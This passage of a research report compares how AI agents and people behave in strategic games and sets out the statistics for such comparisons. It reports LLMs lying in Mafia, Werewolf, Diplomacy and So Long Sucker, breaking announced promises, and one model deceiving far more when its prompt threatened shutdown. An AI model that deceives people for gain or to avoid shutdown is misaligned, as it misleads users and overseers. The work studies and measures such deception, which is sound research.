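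On day four, the judge did better on the AI games, both at naming one mafia member and at naming two, so the result is not as consistent across days as the paper's abstract claims. With only 17 transcripts, the reversal is no evidence that people deceive better late in the game.

The AI transcripts were also about 69 times as long as the human ones. An average AI game ran to about 29,500 words and an average human game to about 430, or about 45 per person. Kao and colleagues rejected the possibility that the long transcripts had overwhelmed the judge, because its accuracy rose as it read more days of the game.

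But accuracy could also rise because the judge can rule out more players each day. Its explanations mention who died at night, and the mafia only kill bystanders. In a ten-player game, a judge that ignored the conversation, ruled out the night's victims and guessed among everyone else would name at least one mafia member 38% of the time on day one and 52% on day four. The real judge's accuracy could therefore improve from day to day even if the length of the transcripts made it worse overall.

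The measure also depends on the bystanders, because a mafia member is harder to spot when innocent players sound similar. In the AI games, every player was a copy of GPT-4o, so they probably all wrote in much the same style. The mafia may therefore have blended in regardless of how well they lied.

The choice of games and judge could also have affected the human result. Kao and colleagues dropped 16 of the 44 human games because of technical problems or because people didn't vote, and the players who remained may have differed from the rest. The judge was an LLM from the company that made the AI players. The human transcripts had been public since 2022, so the judge's training data may have included some of them, with the roles attached.

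### A better test

Having people and agents play in the same game would solve several of these problems. If researchers assigned the mafia roles at random, human and AI mafia members would have to hide among the same mix of bystanders, and the other players' votes would show whom they suspected. Everyone would also need the same limit on message length, because otherwise the length of the messages would reveal which players were agents. Kao and colleagues cite an earlier Werewolf study that mixed people and agents in this way, but it made everyone speak in turn.

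Human judges and LLMs from several companies should then read the transcripts. Each game should count once, at a day chosen in advance, and researchers should report the results with and without any games they exclude. Experienced Mafia players would probably be a tougher comparison than MTurk workers.

The test would also need about 960 games on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference that Kao and colleagues observed. Their 63 games could reliably detect only a difference of about 35 percentage points. A study with 100 games on each side, a more realistic number when people have to be recruited, could detect a difference of about 20 points.

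### When a role looks like a lie

Kao and colleagues counted everything a mafia member said as a lie. Mafia members also say many true things, such as who voted for whom, and bystanders can make false accusations by mistake. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters by analysing 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf, in which 12 models played one another. The wolves have the mafia's role, and some villagers have special roles, such as the seer, who can check one player's allegiance each night.

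A standard text classifier distinguished the wolves from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy, but it may have been detecting differences in role rather than lies. Players with different roles talk about different things, and a similar classifier distinguished special villagers from ordinary ones with 89.8% accuracy, even though both are on the honest side. Cui and colleagues therefore compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, and adjusted for the model and the length of the statement.

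Wolves then used more words expressing certainty and more words expressing uncertainty. They also seemed to use more emotional language, but that difference disappeared without the Chinese word *tai* ("too", as in "too much of a coincidence"). Three human raters, who read 392 statements without knowing the speakers' roles, found that wolves explained themselves excessively and presented themselves as trustworthy more than villagers did. Five LLM judges identified a speaker's side from a single statement 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

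Even the narrower comparison doesn't isolate lying, because wolves also know who their teammates are and have a different goal from villagers. Nobody checked whether any statement was true. Cui and colleagues also say that, without human players, they cannot attribute the patterns to LLMs. People who play the wolf may over-explain just as much. Analysing human Werewolf transcripts in the same way would show which habits come from the role and which from the models.

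### Lies told for gain

Economists often use the sender-receiver game, which Uri Gneezy introduced in 2005, to measure lies that people choose to tell. The sender knows how much each of two options pays both players, and the receiver doesn't. The sender tells the receiver which option is better for the receiver. The rules allow the sender to lie but don't require it. The receiver then picks an option, which determines what both players earn.

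*The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), a review of experiments on honesty and other social behaviour, describes four types of lie that this game can distinguish. The payoffs in the table are invented, and telling the truth earns each player $5.

| Type of lie | Sender gets | Receiver gets |
|---|---|---|
| Black lie | $7 | $3 |
| Altruistic white lie | $3 | $7 |
| Pareto white lie | $7 | $7 |
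| Spiteful lie | $3 | $3 |

Testing an agent on all four kinds of lie shows more than a single lying rate. A selfish player tells black lies and Pareto white lies. A player who tells only Pareto white lies may be willing to lie but not to hurt the receiver, and one who refuses even those seems to object to lying itself. An agent that tells spiteful lies may well have misread the payoffs. Most experiments on how people decide whether to lie have used black lies, so there is less human data to compare against for the other three.

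Some senders tell the truth in order to deceive, because they expect the receiver to do the opposite of what the message recommends. If $q$ is the chance that the receiver follows the message, a selfish sender does best to lie when $q$ is above 1/2 and to tell the truth when it is below. Researchers who count only false messages as deception would record a sender who tells the truth for this reason as honest.

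One popular version of the game reduces this problem. As *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (2019) describes it, the sender reports the result of a die roll, and a receiver who doesn't believe the report picks one of the other five numbers at random. If the sender gains when the receiver names the wrong number, a lie succeeds with probability

$$q + \tfrac{4}{5}(1 - q),$$

and the truth misleads the receiver with probability $1 - q$. Lying is therefore the better way to deceive whenever $q$ is above 1/6, and few senders would expect so little trust. In another variant, which *Gender differences in lying in sender-receiver games* (2017) describes, the receiver makes no choice at all and the sender's message determines the payoffs. That removes the problem completely, and it also suits a comparison with AI agents, because people and agents may expect different amounts of trust.

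A truthful sender may also prefer the $5–$5 split. To check, researchers can let other players choose between the same payoffs without sending a message. If 60% of people take the $7 when no lie is involved and 40% take it when they have to lie, the 20-point difference measures their reluctance to lie. An agent that also lies 40% of the time might take the $7 just as often when no lie is involved, in which case having to lie made no difference to its choice.

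No published study seems to put AI agents and people in the same sender-receiver game. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) comes closest, testing LLMs as advisers whose interests differ from the user's in a one-shot task with free text. Earlier honesty benchmarks gave models nothing to gain from being vague. The 2026 paper also summarises evidence that people share less as interests diverge, but often still reveal more than equilibrium theory predicts. An adviser that matched the equilibrium would therefore be less informative than a typical person.

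*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) had leading models publicly announce what they would do in a group game before they acted. They broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average. Most models didn't acknowledge in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise, so the paper treats the main problem as unreflective pursuit of points rather than strategic deception. However, written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches a decision, so the omission doesn't prove that the models had forgotten their promises. Some broken promises helped the group and others hurt everyone, apparently through errors, which is another reason to classify lies by who benefits. To judge whether 56.6% is high by human standards, we need to compare it with how often people would break the same promises.

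The prompt matters at least as much for deception as for cooperation. In one set of results in *Lying to Win* (2026), a model never deceived its opponent under ordinary instructions or when the prompt only defined what counted as losing. When the prompt threatened it with shutdown, it deceived in 17% to 83% of games, depending on the category of objects in the game. No human experiment has an equivalent threat, so a comparison with people should use the ordinary instructions and report results under threats separately.

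### Cicero in Diplomacy

The best-documented case of an AI agent deceiving or persuading people in mixed play, and one of the oldest, comes from the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, making private, non-binding deals with each other. Players can win without lying, but alliances eventually break down because only one player can win outright.

Meta's Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning system. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, published in *Science* in 2022, reported that Cicero had played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. A high score can't show that an agent is good at deception, though some newspapers credited Cicero with a talent for trickery.

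Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They first had copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games. Some copies could not send messages, while others sent full English, bare statements about moves, or random messages from old games. The type of message hardly affected the results. The most useful type added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, which was indistinguishable from zero, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

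The researchers then ran 24 games in which two to four people played alongside copies of Cicero, knowing that a computer was taking part. Cicero won 20 of them. The human players marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as a truth or a lie. They also entered their planned moves before each round of talks, so the researchers could see whose plans changed.

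If player $i$ sends player $j$ a message about a move $a$, the two automatic measures are

$$\text{broken commitment: } a \notin A^i_{\text{final}}, \qquad \text{persuasion: } a \in A^j_{\text{final}} \text{ and } a \notin A^j_{\text{intent}}.$$

For a broken commitment, $a$ is a move that $i$ promised and then left out of the final orders. For persuasion, $a$ is a move that $j$ had not planned but made after $i$ suggested it. The table shows the results when the other player was a person.

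| Measure | Messages from people | Messages from Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver thought it was a lie | 7.1% | 14.4% |
| The sender broke a commitment | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| An attempt to persuade succeeded | 21.1% | 10.9% |

People suspected Cicero of lying roughly twice as often as they suspected one another, though it seems to have broken its word about half as often as they did. They had also become fairly good at recognising Cicero by the end of a game, so some of the suspicion may have been distrust of a machine. Cicero would therefore rank as more deceptive than the human players if only perceived lies were measured, but less deceptive if only broken commitments were.

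People were poor at spotting each other's lies. They marked 45 of their own messages to other people as lies, and the receivers recognised five. Receivers suspected 7.1% of human messages, so suspecting messages at random at that rate would have caught about three.

People lied more to Cicero than to each other, but the published comparison overstates the difference. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both counts of lies by all the messages people sent, which gives rates of 3.7% and 0.6%. Dividing each count by the messages sent to that type of recipient gives about 5.3% for Cicero (273 of 5,151) and 2.0% for people (45 of 2,276), a ratio of less than three to one rather than six to one.

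The persuasion result is the strongest. The automatic measure was right in 81% of the cases it flagged, and people succeeded almost twice as often as Cicero. The broken-commitment measure was right only 51% of the time, so about half of the cases it flagged were not broken promises. Researchers can still use it to compare people with Cicero if it makes the same errors with both, but people's messages may be harder for software to interpret. In *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), many of the same researchers later built a better detector of human lies in Diplomacy, which also calculates how much each proposed deal would benefit either side. An LLM given the same task flagged many true messages as deceptive.

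Cicero is an old model, and its results do not show how well current models deceive. The method of recording plans before and after each conversation, and asking senders to label their own lies, would work just as well with a new model.

### Mixed play since Cicero

Later work on Diplomacy has focused more on style. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, compared LLMs' messages with those in a large collection of human games. The models' tactics differed from people's, but further training on human messages made them more similar. None of the eight tactics they measured was deception. However, in one of the human collections they used, as in Cicero's games with people, players labelled their own lies. Researchers could therefore compare how often people and current models lie in Diplomacy without recruiting anyone.

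The largest recent test against people comes from a self-published project that has not been peer-reviewed. It uses So Long Sucker, a four-player game that John Nash and three colleagues designed in 1950, in which players have to betray their allies to win. According to *So Long Sucker: AI Deception, "Alliance Banks," and Institutional Lying*, when four models played one another in January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B won 67% of short games and 10% of long ones, while Gemini 3 Flash won 9% of short games and 90% of long ones. Gemini won long games partly by inventing institutions, such as a bank to hold its allies' chips.

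Then 605 people played against AI opponents and, according to the project's website, won 88.4% of their games. If each person faced three AI players, evenly matched players would have won 25%. The result suggests that a model's success at deceiving other models is a poor guide to its success at deceiving people. But people may have won because they played better, whether or not they saw through the lies, and volunteers who seek out a game like this are probably good at it. Unlike the win rate, asking players after each message whether they believed it, as the Diplomacy researchers did, would show how often the deception itself had failed.

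## Testing whether a difference is real

A gap between people's behaviour and an agent's may be due to chance. How likely that is depends on the number of independent observations behind each figure, which in games is usually much smaller than the number of choices.

### What counts as one observation

Choices by the same person are related, because someone who cooperates in one round is more likely than average to cooperate in another. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

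$$1 + (m - 1)r,$$

where $m$ is the number of choices per person and $r$ is the correlation between two choices by the same person. Dividing the total number of choices by the design effect gives the number of independent choices that would carry the same information.

The rock-paper-scissors data in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* contain 129,087 choices by 411 people, or about 314 each. The table shows how much information these choices carry under different assumed correlations.

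| Correlation $r$ | Design effect | Equivalent independent choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 129,087 |
| 0.01 | 4.1 | 31,250 |
| 0.05 | 16.7 | 7,750 |
| 0.2 | 63.6 | 2,030 |
| 1 | 314 | 411 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 makes the margin of error about four times as wide as it would be for independent choices. Longer games would hardly help, because doubling the number of rounds would add the equivalent of about 230 independent choices, while doubling the number of people would add 7,750.

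When players interact, the whole group counts as one observation, as in the recruitment plan for the public goods game. Overlapping transcripts of one Mafia game also count as one observation. The simplest method is to reduce each independent unit to one number, such as a person's win rate or a group's average contribution, and compare those numbers. Researchers can also use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws people or groups at random with replacement, keeping all the data from each one together, and recalculates the gap each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the gap is.

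A thousand runs of one LLM with one prompt show precisely how that LLM responds to that prompt, but they contain no information about other prompts or other LLMs, so they are not equivalent to data from a thousand participants. Suppose an LLM cooperates 70% of the time on average, and its rate varies between equally reasonable wordings of the game with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A thousand runs with one wording would estimate the rate for that wording with a standard error of 1.4 points, but would estimate the average rate across wordings with a standard error of about 15 points. Splitting the thousand runs evenly across ten wordings would reduce the standard error of the average rate to about 5 points.

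A claim about LLMs in general has to be tested on a sample of LLMs. For this purpose, Affonso's 25 models count as at most 25 independent observations, and probably fewer, because models from the same company tend to behave alike.

### Showing that two rates are close

A non-significant difference does not show that people and an agent behave the same, because a small study can miss a large difference. To support a claim of similarity, researchers need an equivalence test. Before they see the data, they have to set a margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter for the claim. Otherwise, they could choose a margin just wide enough to pass.

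Suppose a researcher sets a margin of 10 percentage points for cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report. There, a 10-point change in a player's cooperation rate changes that player's own earnings by 0.5 points. The test then asks whether the data rule out a gap of 10 points or more in either direction. If $d$ is the observed gap, $s$ its standard error and $\Delta$ the margin, the agent passes at the 5% level when

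$$d - 1.645\,s > -\Delta \quad \text{and} \quad d + 1.645\,s < \Delta.$$

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within the margin. In the calculated example below, people cooperate 40% of the time and the agent 44%, with one choice per person and one per agent run.

| People and runs, each | 95% interval for the gap | Significant difference? | 90% interval for the gap | Equivalent within 10 points? |
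|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9.7 to 17.7 | No | −7.5 to 15.5 | No |
| 500 | −2.1 to 10.1 | No | −1.1 to 9.1 | Yes |
| 2,000 | 0.9 to 7.1 | Yes | 1.4 to 6.6 | Yes |

The smallest study supports neither a difference nor similarity. In the largest study, the gap is real but small enough to count as similarity by the researcher's own standard.

Establishing equivalence takes a lot of data. If people and the agent both cooperated exactly 40% of the time, a study would need about 410 people and 410 runs for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. A 5-point margin would require about 1,640 of each. If each person makes several choices, the researcher should multiply the required number of choices by the design effect.

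### When the averages match

Two groups can have the same average but behave very differently. Suppose half the people in a dictator game give nothing and the other half give all 100 points. An LLM that always gives 50 matches their average, even though no person in the group gives 50.

Measures of distance between distributions can detect this. Let $F(x)$ be the share of people who give $x$ or less, and $G(x)$ the same share for the LLM. The Wasserstein distance adds up the gap between the two curves, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance takes the gap at its widest point:

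$$W = \int |F(x) - G(x)|\,dx, \qquad D = \max_x |F(x) - G(x)|.$$

A third measure, total variation, is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. The table compares three invented LLMs with the people above.

| LLM | Average | Wasserstein | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Total variation |
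|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gives 5 or 95, equally often | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always gives 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the Wasserstein distance shows that the second LLM behaves much like people. But the distance from people is the same for the LLM that always splits equally and the one that never gives anything. No single number can replace a chart of the choices. The Wasserstein distance is also in the units of the game, so researchers who average it over several games should first put all the choices on the same scale.

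Chance alone produces some distance, because two random samples from the same population rarely match exactly. Researchers can estimate this minimum by repeatedly drawing a random sample of people, as many as they have LLM runs, and measuring how far each sample is from the remaining people.

The spread of human answers also combines differences between people with each person's own inconsistency, whereas repeated runs of an LLM under one prompt show only the second kind of variation. This doesn't matter if researchers claim that one LLM can stand in for a population, because the LLM has to reproduce the whole spread. But they need several answers from each participant to claim that it is as consistent as a person.

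### A Turing test with games

*A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of whole distributions. The details here are from the preprint, *A Turing Test* (2023). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played eight roles in six games: the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and a test of risk-taking. In the trust game, an investor sends money to a banker, the experimenter triples it, and the banker decides how much to return. Each model played each role in 30 separate sessions. The human data came from 88,595 people on MobLab, mostly college and high school students, in more than 50 countries.

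In Alan Turing's original proposal, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran that version with human judges in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, and three AI systems with suitable prompts passed at least half the time. The test with games uses human data instead of a judge. It draws one choice at random from the model and one from the human data, and the choice that is more common among people counts as more human. The table shows the averages over all eight roles.

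| Player compared with a random person | More typical choice | Equally typical | Less typical choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.0% | 24.7% | 45.3% |
| Another random person | 39.5% | 21.1% | 39.5% |

GPT-4 therefore looked more typical than a random person, and Mei and colleagues conclude that it passes the test while GPT-3.5 fails. GPT-4 did worst as the investor and in the prisoner's dilemma. As the investor, it usually sent half, while people tended towards extremes. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in 91.7% of first rounds, compared with 45.1% for people.

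An LLM can do well on this kind of test by always giving the most common human answer, so a good result doesn't show that it reproduces the variety in human answers. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that always defected would win 45.1% of comparisons and never lose, while one that cooperated exactly as often as people do would win 24.8% and lose the same share.

GPT-4 benefited from this in the ultimatum game. As the proposer it always offered half, the most common human offer, so it won 66.1% of comparisons and tied the rest. Mei and colleagues point out that the result would be different if the judge knew how the AI plays. A judge who knew that GPT-4 always offers half could identify it whenever the person offered something else and guess otherwise, and would be right about 83% of the time.

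Mei and colleagues describe GPT-4 as statistically indistinguishable from a random person, but set no equivalence margin. Their comparison uses 10,000 random draws, but this number doesn't make the result more certain because the draws reuse the same few dozen sessions for each role.

The result also depends on the prompt. Mei and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually accepted ultimatum offers as low as $1 when asked to act as a mathematician, but mostly demanded $50 when asked to act as a legislator. They recommend widening the human sample beyond students and caution that their results describe particular versions of one company's chatbots.

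Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, repeated the test with models from five companies and added the Wasserstein distance. Llama 3.1 405B had the highest win rate of the five flagship models, at 46.4% of comparisons, but its distance was 22.3 from people and only 4.5 from Mistral Large 2. All five flagships were between 20 and 24 from people. An old version of GPT-3.5 was the closest to people of all the versions tested, probably because its answers varied more. GPT-3.5 had failed the original test, so the choice of measure can reverse the ranking.

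Both studies also estimated what the players seemed to want. They assumed that each player maximises

$$b \times \text{own payoff} + (1 - b) \times \text{partner's payoff}.$$

A selfish player has $b = 1$, and a player who maximises the two players' combined payoff has $b = 0.5$. In the study by Mei and colleagues, 0.5 fitted both chatbots best and 0.6 fitted people best, but the formula described people less accurately because they varied more. For the ultimatum game alone, $b = 1$ fitted the chatbots best. A single value of $b$ therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model will act in a particular game.

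### Models of reasoning and error

Economists also fit models of how players reason. In a level-k model, a level-0 player makes some simple choice without thinking about others, and each higher level best-responds to the level below:

$$a^{(k)} = BR(a^{(k-1)}).$$

In the guessing game with a target of two-thirds of the average, if level-0 players guess 50, level-1 players guess about 33 and level-2 players guess about 22.

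In the cognitive hierarchy model, each player instead responds to a mix of all lower levels. The share of players at level $k$ is $\tau^k e^{-\tau}/k!$, where $\tau$ is the average level. *General Social Agents* cites a 2004 finding by Camerer and colleagues that $\tau = 1.5$ often predicts people's choices well. That value puts 22% of people at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and about a fifth at higher levels.

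Quantal response models allow for errors. Players choose better actions more often, but not always. If action $j$ has an expected payoff of $U_j$, its probability is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_a e^{\lambda U_a}}.$$

The precision parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly payoffs affect choices. Suppose defecting earns 5 points more than cooperating. A player with $\lambda = 0$ defects half the time, one with $\lambda = 0.1$ defects 62% of the time, and one with $\lambda = 0.5$ defects 92% of the time. In a quantal response equilibrium, players also have correct expectations about one another's errors. Because $\lambda$ depends on the size of the payoffs, researchers can't compare its values across games with different point scales.

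The formula is the same as the one for an LLM's temperature, with payoffs in place of word scores. However, a low temperature doesn't imply a high $\lambda$, because an LLM that misreads the payoffs may make the same mistake every time.

### What researchers found when they fitted LLMs

Jia and colleagues combined the two ideas in a model where players who reason more deeply also respond more precisely to payoffs. They ran each of 22 LLMs 30 times in each game and estimated $\tau$ separately for every game. The table shows some results from an earlier version of their paper.

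| LLM | Competitive game | Cooperation game | Mixed-motive game | Coordination with uncertain partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 4.23 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 | 4.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 1.97 |

These numbers vary too much between games to describe a stable depth of reasoning. In the mixed-motive game, a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, an LLM that deliberately cooperates would get a $\tau$ near 0, just like one that chooses at random, because every level above 0 favours defection. The high scores are also hard to interpret. Six LLMs have identical scores in the last column, probably because each gave the best answer in all 30 runs, which would show that they solved the game but not how many steps of reasoning they used.

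Asking LLMs to reason step by step did not reliably help. Claude 3 Opus rose from 1.13 to 4.26 in the competitive game but fell from 4.23 to 0.56 in another. The published version, *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025), also reports that longer reasoning does not consistently lead to better decisions. Some LLMs in the study used a maximin strategy, choosing the action with the best worst case. This requires no prediction of what the other player will do, so a level-k model would misdescribe it.

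Jia and colleagues compared LLMs with people in only one game. People ranked in the middle, and 17 of the LLM set-ups had higher estimated reasoning levels. The researchers call this a snapshot, and it cannot support a general claim that LLMs reason more deeply than people.

How LLMs rank can also depend on which behavioural model is fitted to their choices. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) fitted both a level-k and a cognitive hierarchy model to six LLMs in 15 games. The average levels ranged from 0.66 to 1.13 under level-k and from 0.44 to 1.25 under cognitive hierarchy. Llama 3.1 70B ranked first under one and third under the other, based on the same choices. These levels are below the 1.5 that often fits people, but the comparison is loose because no people played these games.

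In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) compared six sizes of the small open model Qwen 2.5 with published human data. He compared the LLM's choices with those expected at each level, but did not fit a full level-k model. The study is a working draft, and newer models may behave differently.

In the guessing game, people's answers spread over several levels, while each version of Qwen concentrated on one or two numbers. The largest version guessed 44.4 at every temperature. This guess falls between levels 0 and 1 if a level-0 player guesses 50, but it matches level 2 if a level-0 player guesses 100. The level assigned to the LLM therefore depends on an assumption about level 0 that we cannot test from its guesses alone.

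In a ten-round public goods game, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while Qwen's rose slightly on average at every model size. The average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between Qwen's contributions and people's was 0.40 to 0.52. Each comparison used 96 people and 96 runs. Two independent samples of 96 from the same population would differ by more than about 0.20 only 5% of the time.

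Raising the temperature widened the spread around one level but did not produce the human mix of levels. Combining versions of Qwen with different settings worked better and raised a measure of relative spread from 0.11 to 0.18, close to the human value of 0.20. But the model and human spreads could still arise for different reasons.

Teo calls the LLM a static player that recalls a contribution level for each type of game. The largest version contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but it did not reduce its contribution in a known last round. This fits Teo's account, but an LLM that recognised the last round and still preferred to cooperate would produce the same data. Many of the larger models that Affonso tested defected in the last round, so the finding does not extend to all LLMs.

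Teo's theoretical paper *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that human choices combine a rational answer with systematic deviations caused by limited reasoning, while LLMs simply retrieve the rational answer to familiar games. The paper fits no behavioural model to data, but it proposes tests that include rewording the game and checking whether deviations depend on earlier rounds. Teo also predicts that naming the opponent, rather than describing opponents only in aggregate, will change the size of these deviations by at least half a standard deviation, so a smaller change would count against the theory. The broader claim is harder to test because the "rational answer" can be a Nash equilibrium in one game and a level-k prediction in another. If the rational answer in the prisoner's dilemma is defection, GPT-4's 91.7% cooperation rate already contradicts the theory.

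### Do models built for people fit AI agents?

Researchers can fit these models to an agent, but the estimates often don't mean what they would for a person. One reason is that in many games, players at different levels choose the same action, so their choices don't identify their level. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, every level above 0 defects. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives another example, in which two players each claim part of a pool of items. Level 1 claims whatever level 0 leaves, and level 2 claims whatever level 1 leaves, so levels 0 and 2 claim the same items. Zhang and Sarkar solve this by using only games in which every level, up to some limit, chooses a different action.

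In one of their games, players pick a number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points, plus 24 more if their number is exactly 2 below the opponent's or 8 more if it is exactly 1 below. Level 0 picks 70, level 1 picks 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10. In a second game, played in a ring of five, the corresponding sequence is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, which players can't follow just by subtracting the same number each time.

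Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B at up to ten levels. In one condition, they described the opponent's level to the LLM. In the other, the LLM saw 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the level. The table shows how often the LLMs chose the right action. Its figures for the second condition are for fairly consistent opponents.

| Game | Told the opponent's level | Inferred it from past moves |
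|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring game | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which everyone pays | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a sum | 49–88% | 1–3% |

Claude had the lowest score in every game in the first condition, mainly because it stopped one step short against more sophisticated opponents. Its individual best responses were usually correct. In the second condition, all four LLMs had great difficulty with the last two games.

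These LLMs can follow a chain of up to ten steps when the prompt describes how far to go. An LLM's level in a given game may therefore depend on its beliefs about its opponent, and a low estimate does not show that it can't reason further. The same is true of people, but they reach their limits much sooner. Experiments with people have usually targeted depths of about four steps at most. Zhang and Sarkar had no human players in these games, so their results don't show how the LLMs compare with people.

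Human-designed models can fail to describe people too, as the rock-paper-scissors study showed. The best check is to fit a behavioural model to choices in some games and test its predictions in others, separately for people and the agent. Researchers can then score those predictions on a scale from 0 for random guessing to 1 for a flexible neural network, as Zhu and colleagues did for people. If a model predicts people well but the agent badly, its parameters are not a sound basis for comparing the two.

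### What to fix in advance and what to report

| Subject | Fix before collecting data | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Whether the unit is a person, a group or a run | Numbers of people, groups, runs and choices, and the correlation within units |
| Main comparison | One measure and, for a claim of similarity, a margin | The gap and its confidence interval, significant or not |
| Distributions | The distance measure and the scale of each game | Charts of all choices, and the distance expected by chance |
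| AI agents | Models, prompt wordings and runs per wording | Results for each model and wording |
| Behavioural models | The level-0 choice, the highest level and the games kept for testing | Accuracy in those games, beside random guessing and a flexible learner |

The report should also include the items on the human baseline checklist, such as how researchers recruited participants.

Researchers also need to plan for multiple tests. Comparing five LLMs with people in eight roles takes 40 tests. Even if no LLM differed from people, two tests on average would be significant at the 5% level, and if the tests were independent, there would be an 87% chance of at least one significant result. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00125. This makes real differences harder to detect, so it is better to choose one main comparison in advance and label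 the others exploratory. Publishing every individual choice, with an identifier for the person, group or run that made it, lets others check the correlations and try a different behavioural model.

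## Checking whether other human data would change the verdict

An agent may do better than one group of people and worse than another. Researchers can often check for this without having the agent play again. They score its existing choices against several human samples and report where the verdict changes.

### How to re-score an agent

1. State the verdict and the score that decides it, for example "earns more points than people do".
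2. Before seeing any results, list the human samples that a reasonable critic might propose. The samples should differ in who the people are, not in the rules of the game.
3. Save every choice the agent made, not just the average.
4. Score those choices against each sample, with a confidence interval that allows for the number of people in it.
5. Report the verdict for each sample and the value at which it would change.

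For a claim of competence, the human sample supplies both the agent's opponents and the people whose results the agent has to beat. Changing the sample usually changes both groups, so the report should state which people filled each role.

In a one-shot game, the agent's saved choices can be compared with other human data. This doesn't work in a repeated game, because people would have reacted to the agent's earlier moves and recorded data can't show how. If the agent's prompt describes its opponents, the agent should choose again with the new opponents described, since a sensible player treats students and game theorists differently.

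### A stag hunt with two human samples

In the stag hunt from earlier, cooperating earns $10q$ points on average and defecting earns $5 + 3q$, where $q$ is the share of partners who cooperate. The advantage of cooperating is therefore

$$7q - 5,$$

which is positive only when $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Suppose people cooperate 60% of the time in one sample and 80% in another. The table shows the average payoff of three invented agents, and of the people themselves, against partners from each sample.

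| Player | Sample at 60% | Sample at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average person in the sample | 6.32 | 7.88 |
| Agent that always cooperates | 6.00 | 8.00 |
| Agent that cooperates 70% of the time | 6.24 | 7.82 |
| Agent that never cooperates | 6.80 | 7.40 |

The agent that always cooperates does worse than people in the first sample and better than people in the second, and the agent that never cooperates does the reverse, even though neither agent changed its behaviour. The agent that cooperates 70% of the time does slightly worse than people in both samples, so the choice between these samples doesn't affect its verdict.

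A short formula gives every point at which the verdict changes. If the agent cooperates with probability $p$, its lead over the average person in the sample is

$$(p - q)(7q - 5).$$

The comparison between an agent and the average person reverses at two human cooperation rates, the agent's own rate and 71%. The third agent cooperates 70% of the time, so it would beat the average person only in a sample where between 70% and 71% of people cooperate.

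Even a single sample can be too small to settle the verdict. If 75 of 100 people cooperate, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 66% to 84%, which includes the threshold. At that cooperation rate, excluding it would take about 565 people. The types of player found among festival visitors in Barcelona imply a cooperation rate of about 44% in stag hunts. Against players like them, cooperating would clearly be a mistake, earning 4.4 points compared with 6.3 for defecting.

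### The best guess for students, readers and theorists

The guessing game, in which the target is two-thirds of the average guess, has much better human data. The equilibrium guess is 0, but in Rosemarie Nagel's original experiments, published in 1995, no student chose 0 and only 6% chose a number below 10.

Three newspapers and magazines then ran the game for their readers in 1997. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) describes the results from about 7,900 entries. In the Economics and Business Review (2025), Siting Estee Lu gives the averages for Nagel's students and for a group of game theorists. The best guess in the table is two-thirds of each average.

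| People | Average guess | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 36.7 | 24.5 |
| Readers of *Expansión*, a Spanish business daily | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| Readers of *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, a German science magazine | 22.1 | 14.7 |
| Readers of the *Financial Times* | 18.9 | 12.6 |
| Game theorists | 17.2 | 11.4 |

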